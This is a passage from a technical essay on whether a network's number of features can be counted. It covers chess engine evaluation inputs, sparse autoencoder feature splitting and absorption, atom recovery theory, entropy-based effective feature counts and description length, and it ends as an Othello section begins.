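Stockfish provides an example of this exchange. In February 2026 the developers removed all the inputs for attacks on a king. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) records that this saved 13 megabytes, and tests designed to detect a loss of 1.75 Elo found none. This is probably because Stockfish doesn't evaluate positions in which a king is in check. It searches the replies first, so the network never evaluates a position where such an attack matters. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458*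 (2026) notes that by the middle of the month the developers had removed every other threat input involving a king. The release notes for Stockfish 19 mention the removal of further redundant threats.

The work of searching grows quickly with depth, though. Suppose each position has 30 legal moves. The standard method, alpha-beta search, skips moves that are provably no better than one already found. Even in the best case, each additional half-move multiplies the work by about 5.5. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search 500 million positions a second. At that speed, looking 12 half-moves ahead would take about three seconds, and looking 20 ahead would take 27 days. Real programs search deeper by abandoning lines that look bad, but they identify those lines partly with the evaluation function, which depends on its features.

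A fork usually wins material within a few moves, so search handles it well. The benefit of a better pawn structure may not appear for 30 moves, and a program that can't search that far ahead needs some sign of it in the current position. This suggests that search mainly replaces features with short-term consequences, and that programs still need the features with long-term ones.

Features also slow the search. In the forum thread *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (2026), the developer who submitted the threat inputs points out that they slow the program by a fixed amount, so they are worth having only in a large network. The developer also estimated that a network of 300 megabytes would play about 100 Elo worse than one of 100 megabytes, presumably because the program would search fewer positions. Another participant had found the larger network slightly better in a different program.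 A chess engine may therefore lack a feature that would have improved its judgement of each position, because computing the feature took too much time.

In the developers' tests, threat inputs appeared to help more when the program had longer to think. The wins, losses and draws correspond to an advantage of roughly two Elo in fast games, four in slower games and seven in very slow ones. If search could replace these inputs, the advantage should have shrunk. The figures are rough, because each test stopped as soon as the result was clear enough, and the slowest games accidentally ran with half the normal memory for storing search results. The advantage may also have grown partly because a slower network matters less when there is plenty of time. Still, threat inputs remained useful to a program that searches far more deeply than any person can.

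The objection about redundancy is harder to answer with a number. Samuel's program used fewer than half of its terms at once, and Stockfish's developers have removed thousands of inputs without making it weaker. Some features also replace others. Stockfish (2026) reports that the network's first hidden layer became much smaller after the threat inputs were added, perhaps because the network no longer had to learn as many features for detecting attacks.

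Nobody has shown that this kind of pruning can reduce the number of features needed for strong chess to a few dozen, and Stockfish's developers were adding new features in the same months that they removed old ones. A network that must choose its move in a single pass can't use search to find a fork, so it probably needs more derived features than a chess engine's evaluation function to play at the same level.

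## The case that no single number exists

Both arguments so far depend on a network having a definite number of features that good enough tools could count. In practice, the count depends on the tools' settings. An SAE with more latents usually yields more features, even when the network and the data are the same. If no setting is the right one, the number of features chess requires is undefined until somebody specifies how to count them.

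### How one latent becomes several

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs of different sizes on a small language model. One latent in a smaller dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents responded to base64, one to the letters, another to the digits, and a third to strings that encoded ordinary text.

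This is feature splitting. It can happen when the network's activation for base64 has a large shared part and a smaller part that differs between the three kinds. An SAE with few latents may have only one for base64. That latent points roughly along the shared part, and the smaller parts become reconstruction error. A larger SAE can give each kind its own latent, which points along the sum of the shared part and that kind's smaller part. This removes most of the error and makes the original latent redundant, because each new latent already includes the shared part. The count for base64 rises from one to three, although the network hasn't changed.

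In that case the larger dictionary captures more detail, but splitting can also happen when there is no detail to gain. Take a simplified game in which five kinds of piece can each attack a square from the north, south, east or west. Suppose a network represents an attack as the sum of two vectors, one for the kind of piece and one for the direction it attacks from. All nine vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

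A dictionary could have nine latents, five for the pieces and four for the sides, with two active for each attack. It could instead have 20 latents, one for each combination, such as "rook from the north", with only one active at a time. Both dictionaries contain the same information and rebuild every activation perfectly.

The sparsity penalty differs, though. With nine latents, two are active, each with strength 1, so the L1 penalty (the sum of the strengths) is 2. With 20 latents, only one is active, and it points along the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Its strength is the length of that sum, √(1² + 1²), so the L1 penalty is about 1.41. Training therefore favours 20 latents over nine. An SAE that keeps only the K largest entries has a similar bias, because the combined latent takes up one of the K places instead of two.

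*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for two latents. If two perpendicular components have strengths a and b, a combined latent incurs a penalty of √(a² + b²), which is always less than the a + b incurred by separate latents. For example, strengths of 3 and 4 give a penalty of 7 separately and 5 together.

The result depends on how the penalty measures sparsity. Jin and colleagues propose one that takes each latent's strengths over a whole batch of inputs, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. If each of the 20 attacks occurs once, the total is about 18.9 for the nine latents and 28.3 for the 20, so this penalty favours nine. (Jin and colleagues apply it only to latents with similar directions, because otherwise it could merge unrelated features.)

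Researchers who choose a penalty for a real network also partly choose the count, because nobody knows in advance which vectors the network uses. The example here is different because it started with nine vectors, so someone who believes in a definite count can reasonably say that nine is correct and that the first penalty produced the wrong count.

### General features and their special cases

Every pinned knight is a pinned piece, so a natural dictionary for chess might have one latent for pins in general and another for whatever is particular to pinned knights. Both would be active whenever a knight was pinned, and a single latent that combined them would incur a smaller sparsity penalty.

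*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that, under the standard L1 loss, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another is, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. In any dictionary that does contain such a pair, some small change would reduce the loss.

A dictionary can avoid the problem by splitting the general latent into separate ones for pinned knights, pinned bishops and so on. It can also keep the general latent but leave it inactive for pinned knights, so that it means "a pinned piece other than a knight". In the second case, called absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. David Chanin and colleagues described absorption in 2024, with examples such as a latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short". Dorrell treats it as a form of splitting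 in which one of the new categories is "none of the others".

Absorption makes it hard to tell which general concepts a network has. Suppose a network has a general feature for pins and five more, one for each kind of piece that can be pinned. After complete splitting, an SAE would have five latents instead of six. None would cover every pin, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network has no general feature for pins. Absorption may also be one reason latents from Leela Chess Zero often fail to activate in positions that fit their descriptions.

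Dorrell tested the theory on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Among about 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 latents, none broke the conditions for an optimal dictionary on the kind of web text used in training. Some pairs broke them on French and German text and on code. For example, one latent that responded to islands and beaches in web text was active in code only inside nested indentation, where a more general indentation latent was always active too. A set of latents that suits one collection of text can therefore describe the same network poorly on another.

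### How far splitting can go

If an input activates two latents, a new latent pointing straight at that input can describe it more sparsely. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, this reasoning leads to an optimal dictionary with one latent for each input. For a game, that would be a lookup table with one entry for every position in the sample.

Some data need fewer latents than that. Inputs that lie in the same direction from the dictionary's bias (the constant b in the decoder) can share a latent, and inputs close enough to the bias need none. In the attack example, splitting would stop at 20 because there are only 20 different activations. Dorrell also trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. So the count can stop rising as the dictionary gets wider, but where it stops depends on the sample of inputs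 and on the penalty strength λ.

This theory describes ideal dictionaries. A standard SAE's simple encoder limits how it can assign latents to inputs, and training doesn't always find the best solution. One latent per input is therefore a theoretical limit, and practical dictionaries are much smaller.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) show with a toy experiment in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that the standard loss can be lower for an SAE with far too many latents, even when the right number seems obvious. Their data formed two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so an ideal SAE would have two latents, one for each cloud. They compared it with an SAE of 1,000 latents, with directions drawn at random from the same clouds.

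The random SAE had a lower total loss at every penalty strength Makelov and colleagues compared. They estimated the losses for an unlimited supply of data, so overfitting to a small sample can't explain the result. The random SAE probably did better because the random variation within each cloud is large, with a typical length of about 10, while each cloud's centre is only 2 from the origin. An SAE with 1,000 latents can reconstruct much more of that variation than one with two.

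The experiment shows that researchers can't assume the dictionary with the lowest loss has the correct number of latents. It doesn't show how often this problem occurs in real networks, where the variation around a feature may consist of other features worth finding.

### Comparing dictionaries of the same network

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a set that is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units can be broken down further). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

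To test whether a dictionary was complete, Leask and colleagues added latents to it from a larger dictionary, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing that information. If it gets worse, the information was already there and has now been added twice. They could usually predict the outcome from the cosine similarity between the new latent and its closest match in the smaller dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for latents that point in the same direction and 0 for latents at right angles. Adding a latent tended to improve the reconstruction when the similarity was below about 0.7.

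Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were below that threshold. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smallest dictionary, which had 768, closely matched it. Adding the new latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

The other 879 latents overlapped with ones already in the smaller dictionary. Some were similar to several of those, as combined latents would be. In the example of the attacks, "rook from the north" has a similarity of 0.71 to both the "rook" and "north" latents, so it would barely pass the threshold for each.

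Larger dictionaries both split old latents and add missing features, so a rising count doesn't show how much of the increase is new information. This rules out two simple ways of finding the true count. Researchers can't rely on the smallest dictionary that reconstructs the activations well, because it may miss features that a larger one would find. They also can't just increase the width until the count stops rising, because splitting may keep raising the count without adding new information.

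To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each original latent. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

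This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries have meaningful parts. It's weaker evidence that the latents consist only of those parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variation in the original directions. The rest of the Einstein direction could be specific to Einstein. The parts may not be atomic either, since they come from another sparse dictionary whose width the researchers chose.

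Evidence is mixed on whether SAEs learn a unique set of features. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94 percent of latents had a close match. But Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found much lower agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Only about 30 percent of the latents appeared in both dictionaries.

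The studies used different models and different ways of matching latents. The type of SAE also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty, like Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, were more stable than SAEs that keep the K largest entries. Still, two dictionaries can have the same number of latents without describing the same features. With 30 percent overlap, pooling two dictionaries of 131,000 latents would give about 223,000 different latents, and a dictionary from a third seed would probably add more.

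### Dictionaries for narrow tasks

Most of this evidence comes from general language models, but splitting also appears when the task or the data are narrow, so it doesn't require wide subject matter.

Makelov and colleagues' main experiment covered a single task. GPT-2 small read a sentence that names two people and then repeats one name as the person giving something away, and it had to supply the other name. For example, if Mary and John are out shopping and John hands over a book, the answer is Mary. Makelov and colleagues defined each sentence by the repeated name, the other name and their order. With 216 possible names, that makes 434 features (216 for each role and two for the order). They built a dictionary from these features by averaging activations. The dictionary reconstructed the activations well with three active features at a time, and replacing one feature with another could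 change the model's answer.

SAEs trained on the same task gave a very different count. In one part of the network, representing the order of the names should need only two latents, but the SAEs used ten or more. Each was active for a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common. SAEs trained with other random seeds or on other sentences found similar latents more often than chance would predict, so the extra latents weren't just an accident of training.

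In the same part of the network, the SAEs learned recognisable latents for at most 22 of the 216 repeated names, even when the dictionary had 8,192 latents. They learned latents for the other names much more easily, probably because the network represents those names slightly more strongly. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the stronger features, more of the missing ones appeared. So an SAE can have too many latents for one property and too few for another, and making it wider doesn't necessarily fix either problem.

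In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) studied networks whose only task is to label regions of brain scans. Tumour scans have only four labels, three for parts of the tumour and one for the background. They trained SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. They chose 16 as the best compromise, because the smallest SAEs gave broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the largest split features further and had many more dead latents.

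Even at that width, each part of the tumour had several latents, which differed in the location, spread and depth of their activity in the brain. These may well be real features, because a network that outlines a tumour has to represent its position and shape. The number of labels is therefore a poor guide to the number of features. The increase in dead latents could mean that few features were left for the largest dictionary to learn, or that training had failed to make use of those latents.

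*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers. The researchers turned each abstract into a list of numbers with a general OpenAI model, so only the text was specific to astronomy. Their main dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. Some latents appeared at several sizes, others were more specific versions of latents in smaller dictionaries, and a few had no counterpart in the smaller dictionaries.

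None of these dictionaries had any dead latents at the end of training, partly because the training method was designed to revive them. The number of features recovered was therefore exactly the width that O'Neill and colleagues had chosen. With the number of active latents held fixed, each doubling of the width reduced the reconstruction error by roughly 10 percent, so the error didn't provide a natural stopping place either.

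O'Neill and colleagues also found "families" in which a general latent was often active together with more specific ones. They counted two latents as related even if the two were active together in only a tenth of the relevant cases. The finding is therefore consistent with Dorrell's proof, which rules out only pairs in which one latent is never active without the other.

### Whether a network consists of features

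A better extraction method might solve some of these problems, but it would still work only if there were separate features to find. For many ordinary concepts, it isn't obvious what counts as one concept. A weak king in chess could be one concept or a combination of missing pawns, open lines and nearby attackers, and players can use the phrase without deciding which.

One possible test is how the rest of the network uses the information. If later layers always respond to "rook" and "north" separately, nine features describe the attacks well. If a later layer responds to "rook from the north" in a way it doesn't respond to either part alone, the combination is arguably a feature too. The test could give different results for different layers, so even complete knowledge of the network might not produce a single count.

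Some of a network's knowledge may not be stored as features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example from computer chess in the 1970s. A programmer complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. But no part of the program contained that rule. The early queen moves resulted from how its parts worked together.

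Dennett argues that explicit representations can't explain everything a system does. Suppose a network stores the rule for how a knight moves. Something still has to apply the rule, and if that process needed another stored rule, the chain would never end. At some point, the network must produce the right behaviour without using another stored rule. It may also use internal variables, such as a count of how often it has repeated a step, that don't correspond to any property of the input.

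Under this argument, researchers can still count the features that a network does represent, and there is good evidence that networks represent many. But the count may leave out part of what the network has learned. A chess network with few features could still be hard to explain if much of its skill came from how it combined them.

### What a count needs to include

The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues show how much a feature count depends on how accurate the reconstruction must be. In the table, "performance recovered" measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. At 100 percent, GPT-2 predicts as well as it does with the real activations, and at 0 percent, it does as badly as when the activations are set to zero.

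| Dictionary width | Average active latents | Reconstruction error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Of the eight dictionaries, the smallest that recovers 95 percent of performance has 3,072 latents. For 97 percent the figure is 12,288, and for 98 percent it is 98,304. The number of latents active at once hardly changes, so the claim that GPT-2 small uses about 40 features at a time depends much less on dictionary width than any claim about the total does.

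Even the number of features active at once depends on the sparsity setting, and so does the dictionary width needed for a given accuracy. In O'Neill and colleagues' astronomy experiments, a dictionary of 3,072 latents with 64 active had an error of 0.142, while one of 12,288 latents with only 16 active had an error of 0.196. The smaller dictionary was more accurate because it could use more latents for each abstract.

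A feature count is incomplete without the dictionary's width, its sparsity and the accuracy of its reconstruction. Peng and colleagues argue that some networks have a definite set of features that larger dictionaries gradually recover, but a count from any one dictionary would still need these figures to show how much of the set it had found. Comparisons between networks need them too. If a chess network appears to have 5,000 features and a language model 50,000, the difference might only reflect the widths the researchers chose.

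## The case that a count can be recovered

Two dictionaries of different widths can differ in how they describe a network even if each contains part of the same underlying set of features. Peng and colleagues call these features atoms. They work out when the set of atoms is unique and what SAEs of different widths should learn in that case.

### When the set of features is unique

The theory starts from the assumption that every activation f(x) has the form

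f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is the input, the M columns of A are the directions of the atoms, and z(x) lists their strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. The directions can overlap, but two different lists of strengths must never produce the same activation. Formally, there is a constant γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. (The difference between two lists with K entries each has at most 2K.)

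Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary describes the activations as economically, provided that every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Any competing dictionary that meets the same limit on overlap and reproduces every activation exactly must sometimes have at least K latents active. With fewer than M latents, it must sometimes have at least 2K active. If it has exactly M latents and never more than K active, it is the original dictionary with its atoms reordered.

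The data determine whether a combination of directions is an atom. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its activations lie only along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Three atoms, with one active at a time, describe them. A dictionary without the diagonal can still reproduce every activation, but it needs two active latents for each diagonal point instead of one. Now suppose the first two directions mix in every proportion, so the activations fill the whole area between them. No finite set of latents can cover that area with only one active at a time, and the diagonal is just one mixture among many. In this case there are two atoms, and both can be active at once.

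In the earlier example of attacks on a square, a network adds one of five vectors for the attacking piece to one of four for its direction. If both vectors always have strength 1, only 20 activations occur, and the theorem identifies the 20 combinations as the atoms. The nine original vectors form a smaller dictionary, but it needs twice as many active latents. If the two strengths varied independently, 20 latents would no longer be enough. The theorem still wouldn't guarantee that the answer is nine, because it requires every pair of atoms to occur together, and one attacker can't be both a rook and a knight.

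Board games often break this condition. White has only one king, so "white king on e1" and "white king on g1" can't both be true. In fact, no game with finitely many positions can exactly satisfy the condition when K is more than one, because a finite set of activations always fits on a finite number of lines. The same applies to any model with a maximum input length, so the theorem is an idealisation. It probably fits text better than chess, since topics in a text combine more freely than pieces on a board.

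### What a small dictionary should find

Real SAEs usually have fewer than M latents and reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' "recovery principle" covers this case. Let p_i be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom outside the m most common. A dictionary with m latents and an error close to the lowest possible will contain a close match for atom i whenever

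p_i ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary gets wider, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test. Each dictionary should therefore contain the most common atoms, and a wider one should also contain rarer ones. The proof assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents, K, and that no atom always appears with another.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the guarantee covers only about the first √(m/C) atoms. For a dictionary of 4,096 latents, that is fewer than about 64 atoms, because the constant C in the proof is larger than 1. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the atoms, so the true limit is probably far less strict.

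A separate theorem covers atoms that depend on each other, such as "a pinned piece" and "a pinned knight". Under similar conditions, a wide enough dictionary has a latent for the general atom and one for each special case, each active exactly when its atom is. This is compatible with Dorrell's proof, which rules out such pairs in an optimal dictionary, because that proof applies to SAEs that penalise the strengths of their latents, while Peng and colleagues only limit how many can be active. If the limit allows both latents to be active at once, merging them doesn't improve the dictionary.

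Splitting should therefore be temporary. With room for one latent about pins, a dictionary learns a general one. With room for two, it may learn "pinned knight" and "pinned bishop" and lose the general latent. With room for three, it can learn the general latent alongside both specific ones.

### Tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, which programs use to search and compare texts. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the embeddings of about 90 million texts.

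Peng and colleagues called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and no two latents sharing a match. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent were persistent for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron. The table gives more results for Gemini and the share of latents that had a match when they retrained a dictionary of the same width from a different random seed.

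| Dictionary width | Persistent latents | Share persistent | Share matched after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 | 59.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 2,974 | 72.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 15,881 | 48.5% | 54.5% |

A similarity threshold of 0.7 is generous. In the attack example, "rook from the north" would just pass as a match for "rook", so a general latent could seem to persist after it had split. Peng and colleagues also compared which texts activated the latents, and this test is harder to pass by accident. If all 20 attacks were equally common, the activity of "rook" and "rook from the north" would correlate at only 0.46. When the test required a correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7 percent of the 4,096 latents persisted for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron, which splitting can't easily explain.

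Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory implies. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a random persistent latent was more common than a random non-persistent one 80 to 92 percent of the time.

Many latents also recurred when the training data changed. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 percent of latents had a match in a dictionary from another collection. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was typically about 1 percent and never above 15 percent.

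The evidence that lost general latents return is less clear. With 512 latents, the Gemini dictionary had one for words starting with "a", and it was active on 96 percent of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" was active on only 24 percent of those "ab" words, because more specific latents had taken over. With 131,072 latents, the figure rose back to 95 percent.

However, the largest dictionary could use 128 latents at once, while the two smaller ones could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every width they retested, the dip disappeared. This fits their view that splitting happens when a dictionary has too little room, but the limit on active latents may have mattered more than the width. Widening a dictionary without also raising that limit may not bring the general features back.

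### What the tests leave open

Persistence doesn't give a total, because the number of persistent Gemini latents was still rising at a width of 32,768, with no sign of a plateau. The share of latents that persisted had fallen below half by then, even though latents at that width needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. Retraining at the same width reproduced only 54.5 percent of the latents, so many aren't stable enough to count. Some of those that weren't reproduced may be rare atoms that a larger dictionary would find reliably, and others may be products of the training method, but the tests can't separate the two.

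Dictionaries can also agree with one another and still be wrong, because they share a training method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes tests on artificial data where researchers knew the true directions. In one test, SAEs explained 67 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 3 of 3,200 directions. When the data were generated differently, SAEs recovered almost all of the directions. The survey also covers evidence more favourable to a definite count. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappear after retraining carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text.

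Peng and colleagues studied only text embeddings, and they suggest testing activations inside language models next. A game network may behave differently, because an embedding summarises a finished text, while a middle layer of a chess network also has to hold intermediate results for later layers to use.

The theory also assumes that features are sparse and have one direction each. Modular addition doesn't fit, because every input has a position on every circle the network uses, so the features aren't sparse. Peng and colleagues argue that some circles are compatible with atoms. In Gemini's embeddings of calendar dates, for example, twelve latents related to months were enough to reproduce a curved arrangement of the year. This shows that sparse latents can describe a circle, but a network that adds angles may still use the circle as a single unit.

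### Effective features

A researcher could also accept that a dictionary contains some unnecessary latents and give less weight to those the network rarely uses. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues do this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) using entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread.

They add up each latent's strength over a large sample of inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent i a share p_i, and the shares add up to 1. The entropy is

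H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

If n latents have equal shares, each p_i is 1/n and the entropy is ln n. Taking the exponential gives back n. Bereska and colleagues therefore define the number of effective features as

F = e^H

When the shares are unequal, F is the number of equally used latents that would have the same entropy. For example, four latents with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 × ln 2, or about 1.21, so F is about 3.4. F would be 4 if the shares were equal, and close to 1 if one latent had a share of nearly 1.

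Splitting a latent into several still raises F, so the measure needs a dictionary that doesn't split latents too freely. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a 64-neuron network that had to compute the parity of one of three groups of four binary digits, with a label indicating which group to use. As they increased the dictionary from 32 to 1,024 latents, F levelled off with a sparsity penalty λ of 0.1 or 1, but kept rising throughout with λ = 0.01. With λ = 10, the penalty suppressed the features.

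This is direct evidence that a count need not grow with dictionary width. But the researcher still has to choose λ, and Bereska and colleagues accept that changing the settings shifts the results. They recommend using F mainly to compare networks under identical settings.

They make a partial exception for two small algorithms, reversing a sequence and sorting it. The sequences had at most five symbols, drawn from an alphabet of five. Some networks came from Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer, and others learned the tasks from scratch. Both kinds had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting.

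The Tracr network for reversal had 45 dimensions. Bereska and colleagues compressed it into fewer and fewer, and F stayed near 12 until only about 12 dimensions were left. Below that, F fell with the number of dimensions, and the network eventually failed. The count therefore agrees with the number of dimensions the network needed, which makes it more credible than a count from a dictionary alone. However, it applies only to these short sequences, and all the dictionaries had 100 latents and the same penalty.

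F can also change a great deal while the task stays the same. A network learning to add modulo 53 had many effective features while it memorised examples. The number dropped sharply when the network began to answer unseen examples correctly, presumably because a general rule had replaced the memorised answers. In the parity networks, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) cut F by up to half.

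Bereska and colleagues also trained image classifiers on pictures altered to cause mistakes. This as much as doubled F when there were two categories and lowered it by up to 60 percent when there were ten. So even a perfect measurement of F would describe only one trained network, and another network could do the same task with a different F.

### Why rare tactics barely register

In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active at least once, but Bereska and colleagues report only 5,600 effective features. (The paper also gives a count of 10,000 for this layer and doesn't explain the difference.) The effective count is lower because a few latents accounted for much of the activity while thousands were rarely active.

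That is reasonable for measuring how a network uses its capacity, but it's a poor way to count what a strong chess player knows. If a chess network has 100 common features that it uses equally, with 20 of them active in each position at strength 1, F is 100. Adding a feature for a tactic that occurs in one position out of 20,000, also at strength 1, raises F by only about 0.002, because the feature accounts for about 1 part in 400,000 of the activity. Adding 1,000 such features raises F only to about 102, although the network now has 1,100 features.

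F is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that ecologists use to count species. The measures differ in how much weight they give to rare species. For this network, the measure that ignores frequency gives 1,100 features, F gives about 102, and one that favours common features more strongly gives 100.5. All three are valid, but only the count of 1,100 reflects the argument that exceptions make strong play complicated.

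Weighting features by the length of their directions instead of their use would avoid this problem. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, do this for artificial networks whose feature directions they know. If feature i has a direction of length s_i, their count is

r = (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴

If all 1,100 features in the chess example had directions of equal length, r would be 1,100. In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers would have to get them from a dictionary. An SAE usually scales all its latents' directions to the same length.

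Rare features can also go missing because a network is too narrow to represent them. Guo and colleagues gave their networks 10,000 possible features, with about 50 active in each input. Narrow networks represented only some of the features, and wider ones represented more, up to all 10,000. When some features were more common than others, the networks tended to represent the common ones first. A small chess network might therefore lack a feature for a rare tactic, in which case no extraction method could recover it.

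### Representable, readable and computable features

Shi and colleagues conclude that "How many features does a model have?" has no answer until you specify the kind of count. They distinguish the number of features a layer can represent, the number that can be read from it together, and the number a network can compute. They treat dictionary width separately, as a choice made in training, and find no evidence that any one width is correct.

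The number of features a layer can represent depends on the precision of its activations. A layer of 512 numbers with 16 bits each can store at most 8,192 independent yes-or-no facts. If only a few facts are true at once, the layer can represent far more.

A network can store features that are hard to read, so the number of features counted depends on the method used to read them. Suppose one number in a chess network is 1 when there is only a pin, −1 when there is only a fork, and 0 when there is neither or both. Suppose also that pins and forks occur independently, each in 1 percent of positions. A method that treats positive values as pins and negative values as forks is wrong only when both occur, which is once in 10,000 positions, and it explains about 99 percent of the variation in each feature. A method that can only multiply the number by a constant and add another constant explains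 just half. If a feature counts as readable only when at least 95 percent of its variation is explained, the count is two with the first method and zero with the second.

The choice of reader matters even more in large layers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width that a single linear reader needs grows with the square of the number of features active at once, while the width needed by a method that searches for the sparsest explanation grows only in proportion to that number. Going from 10 active features to 30 therefore multiplies the required width by about nine for the linear reader and about three for the sparse search.

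A network needs more room to compute new features than to store them. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit for networks with a fixed number of layers and limited precision. If such a design must be able to compute any set of functions from certain broad families, the number of outputs can grow no faster than m²/log m, where m is the width. For a width of 512, that is tens of thousands, ignoring constant factors. This limit matters for strong play because a network has to work out a pin or fork before it can store one. But it applies to designs that must handle every set of functions in a family, and a network that plays only chess needs just one set.

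All three are limits on what a network could do, and a trained network may stay well below them. Shi and colleagues found no study that counted a trained network's readable features per dimension against a stated list, with a stated accuracy and type of reader. Board games are well suited to such a count because researchers can list every raw property and check each one.

### Choosing a width by description length

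One could choose the dictionary that gives the shortest complete description of the activations. The description length is the number of bits needed to write down the dictionary, the latents active for each input, their strengths, and the remaining error. A narrow dictionary leaves a large error to describe, while a very wide one takes more bits to store and more bits to identify each active latent.

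Bereska and colleagues credit Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey with applying this idea to SAEs in 2024. The idea can also help decide what a feature should look like. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study of image models in which Fel and colleagues used description length to compare dictionaries of single directions with dictionaries of small groups of directions. The comparison favoured the groups.

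Doubling the dictionary's width adds about one bit to the name of each active latent, so naming 32 active latents takes about 32 more bits per input. Suppose the layer has 512 dimensions and the remaining error behaves like random noise of equal size in each. If doubling the width cuts the squared error by 10 percent, describing the error takes about 39 fewer bits, so the wider dictionary gives a shorter description overall. With a cut of only 5 percent, the reduction is about 19 bits and the narrower dictionary is better. The wider dictionary also takes more space to store, but this becomes negligible per input when the sample is large enough. Description length therefore gives researchers a reason to stop widening the dictionary even when the error is still falling.

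It can also reverse the preference for splitting in the attack example. If all 20 attacks are equally common, naming one of 20 combined latents takes about 4.3 bits, and so does naming one of five pieces and one of four directions. The nine-latent dictionary is smaller, so its total description is shorter. But this assumes that the code relies on every attack having exactly one piece and one direction. A code that allows any two of the nine latents needs about 5.2 bits per attack. If each vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits, the nine-latent dictionary saves about 90,000 bits of storage, but the longer names use up that saving once roughly 106,000 attacks have been encoded. With more attacks than that, the 20-latent dictionary gives the shorter total description.

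The best width also depends on how many positions the researcher collects. A latent for a tactic that occurs once in 20,000 positions takes 8,192 bits to store at the same precision. In a sample of a million positions, it would be active about 50 times and would have to save at least 164 bits each time to offset its storage. In a sample of 100 million, it would only have to save about 1.6 bits each time.

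## Othello: what the rules need and what a network learns

Othello is a good game for comparing the number of features the rules require with the number a network learns, because its rules are simple enough to count the required features and researchers can leave strategy out. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned the game from lists of moves, without being given the rules or told that the game has a board. The standard version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it had to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

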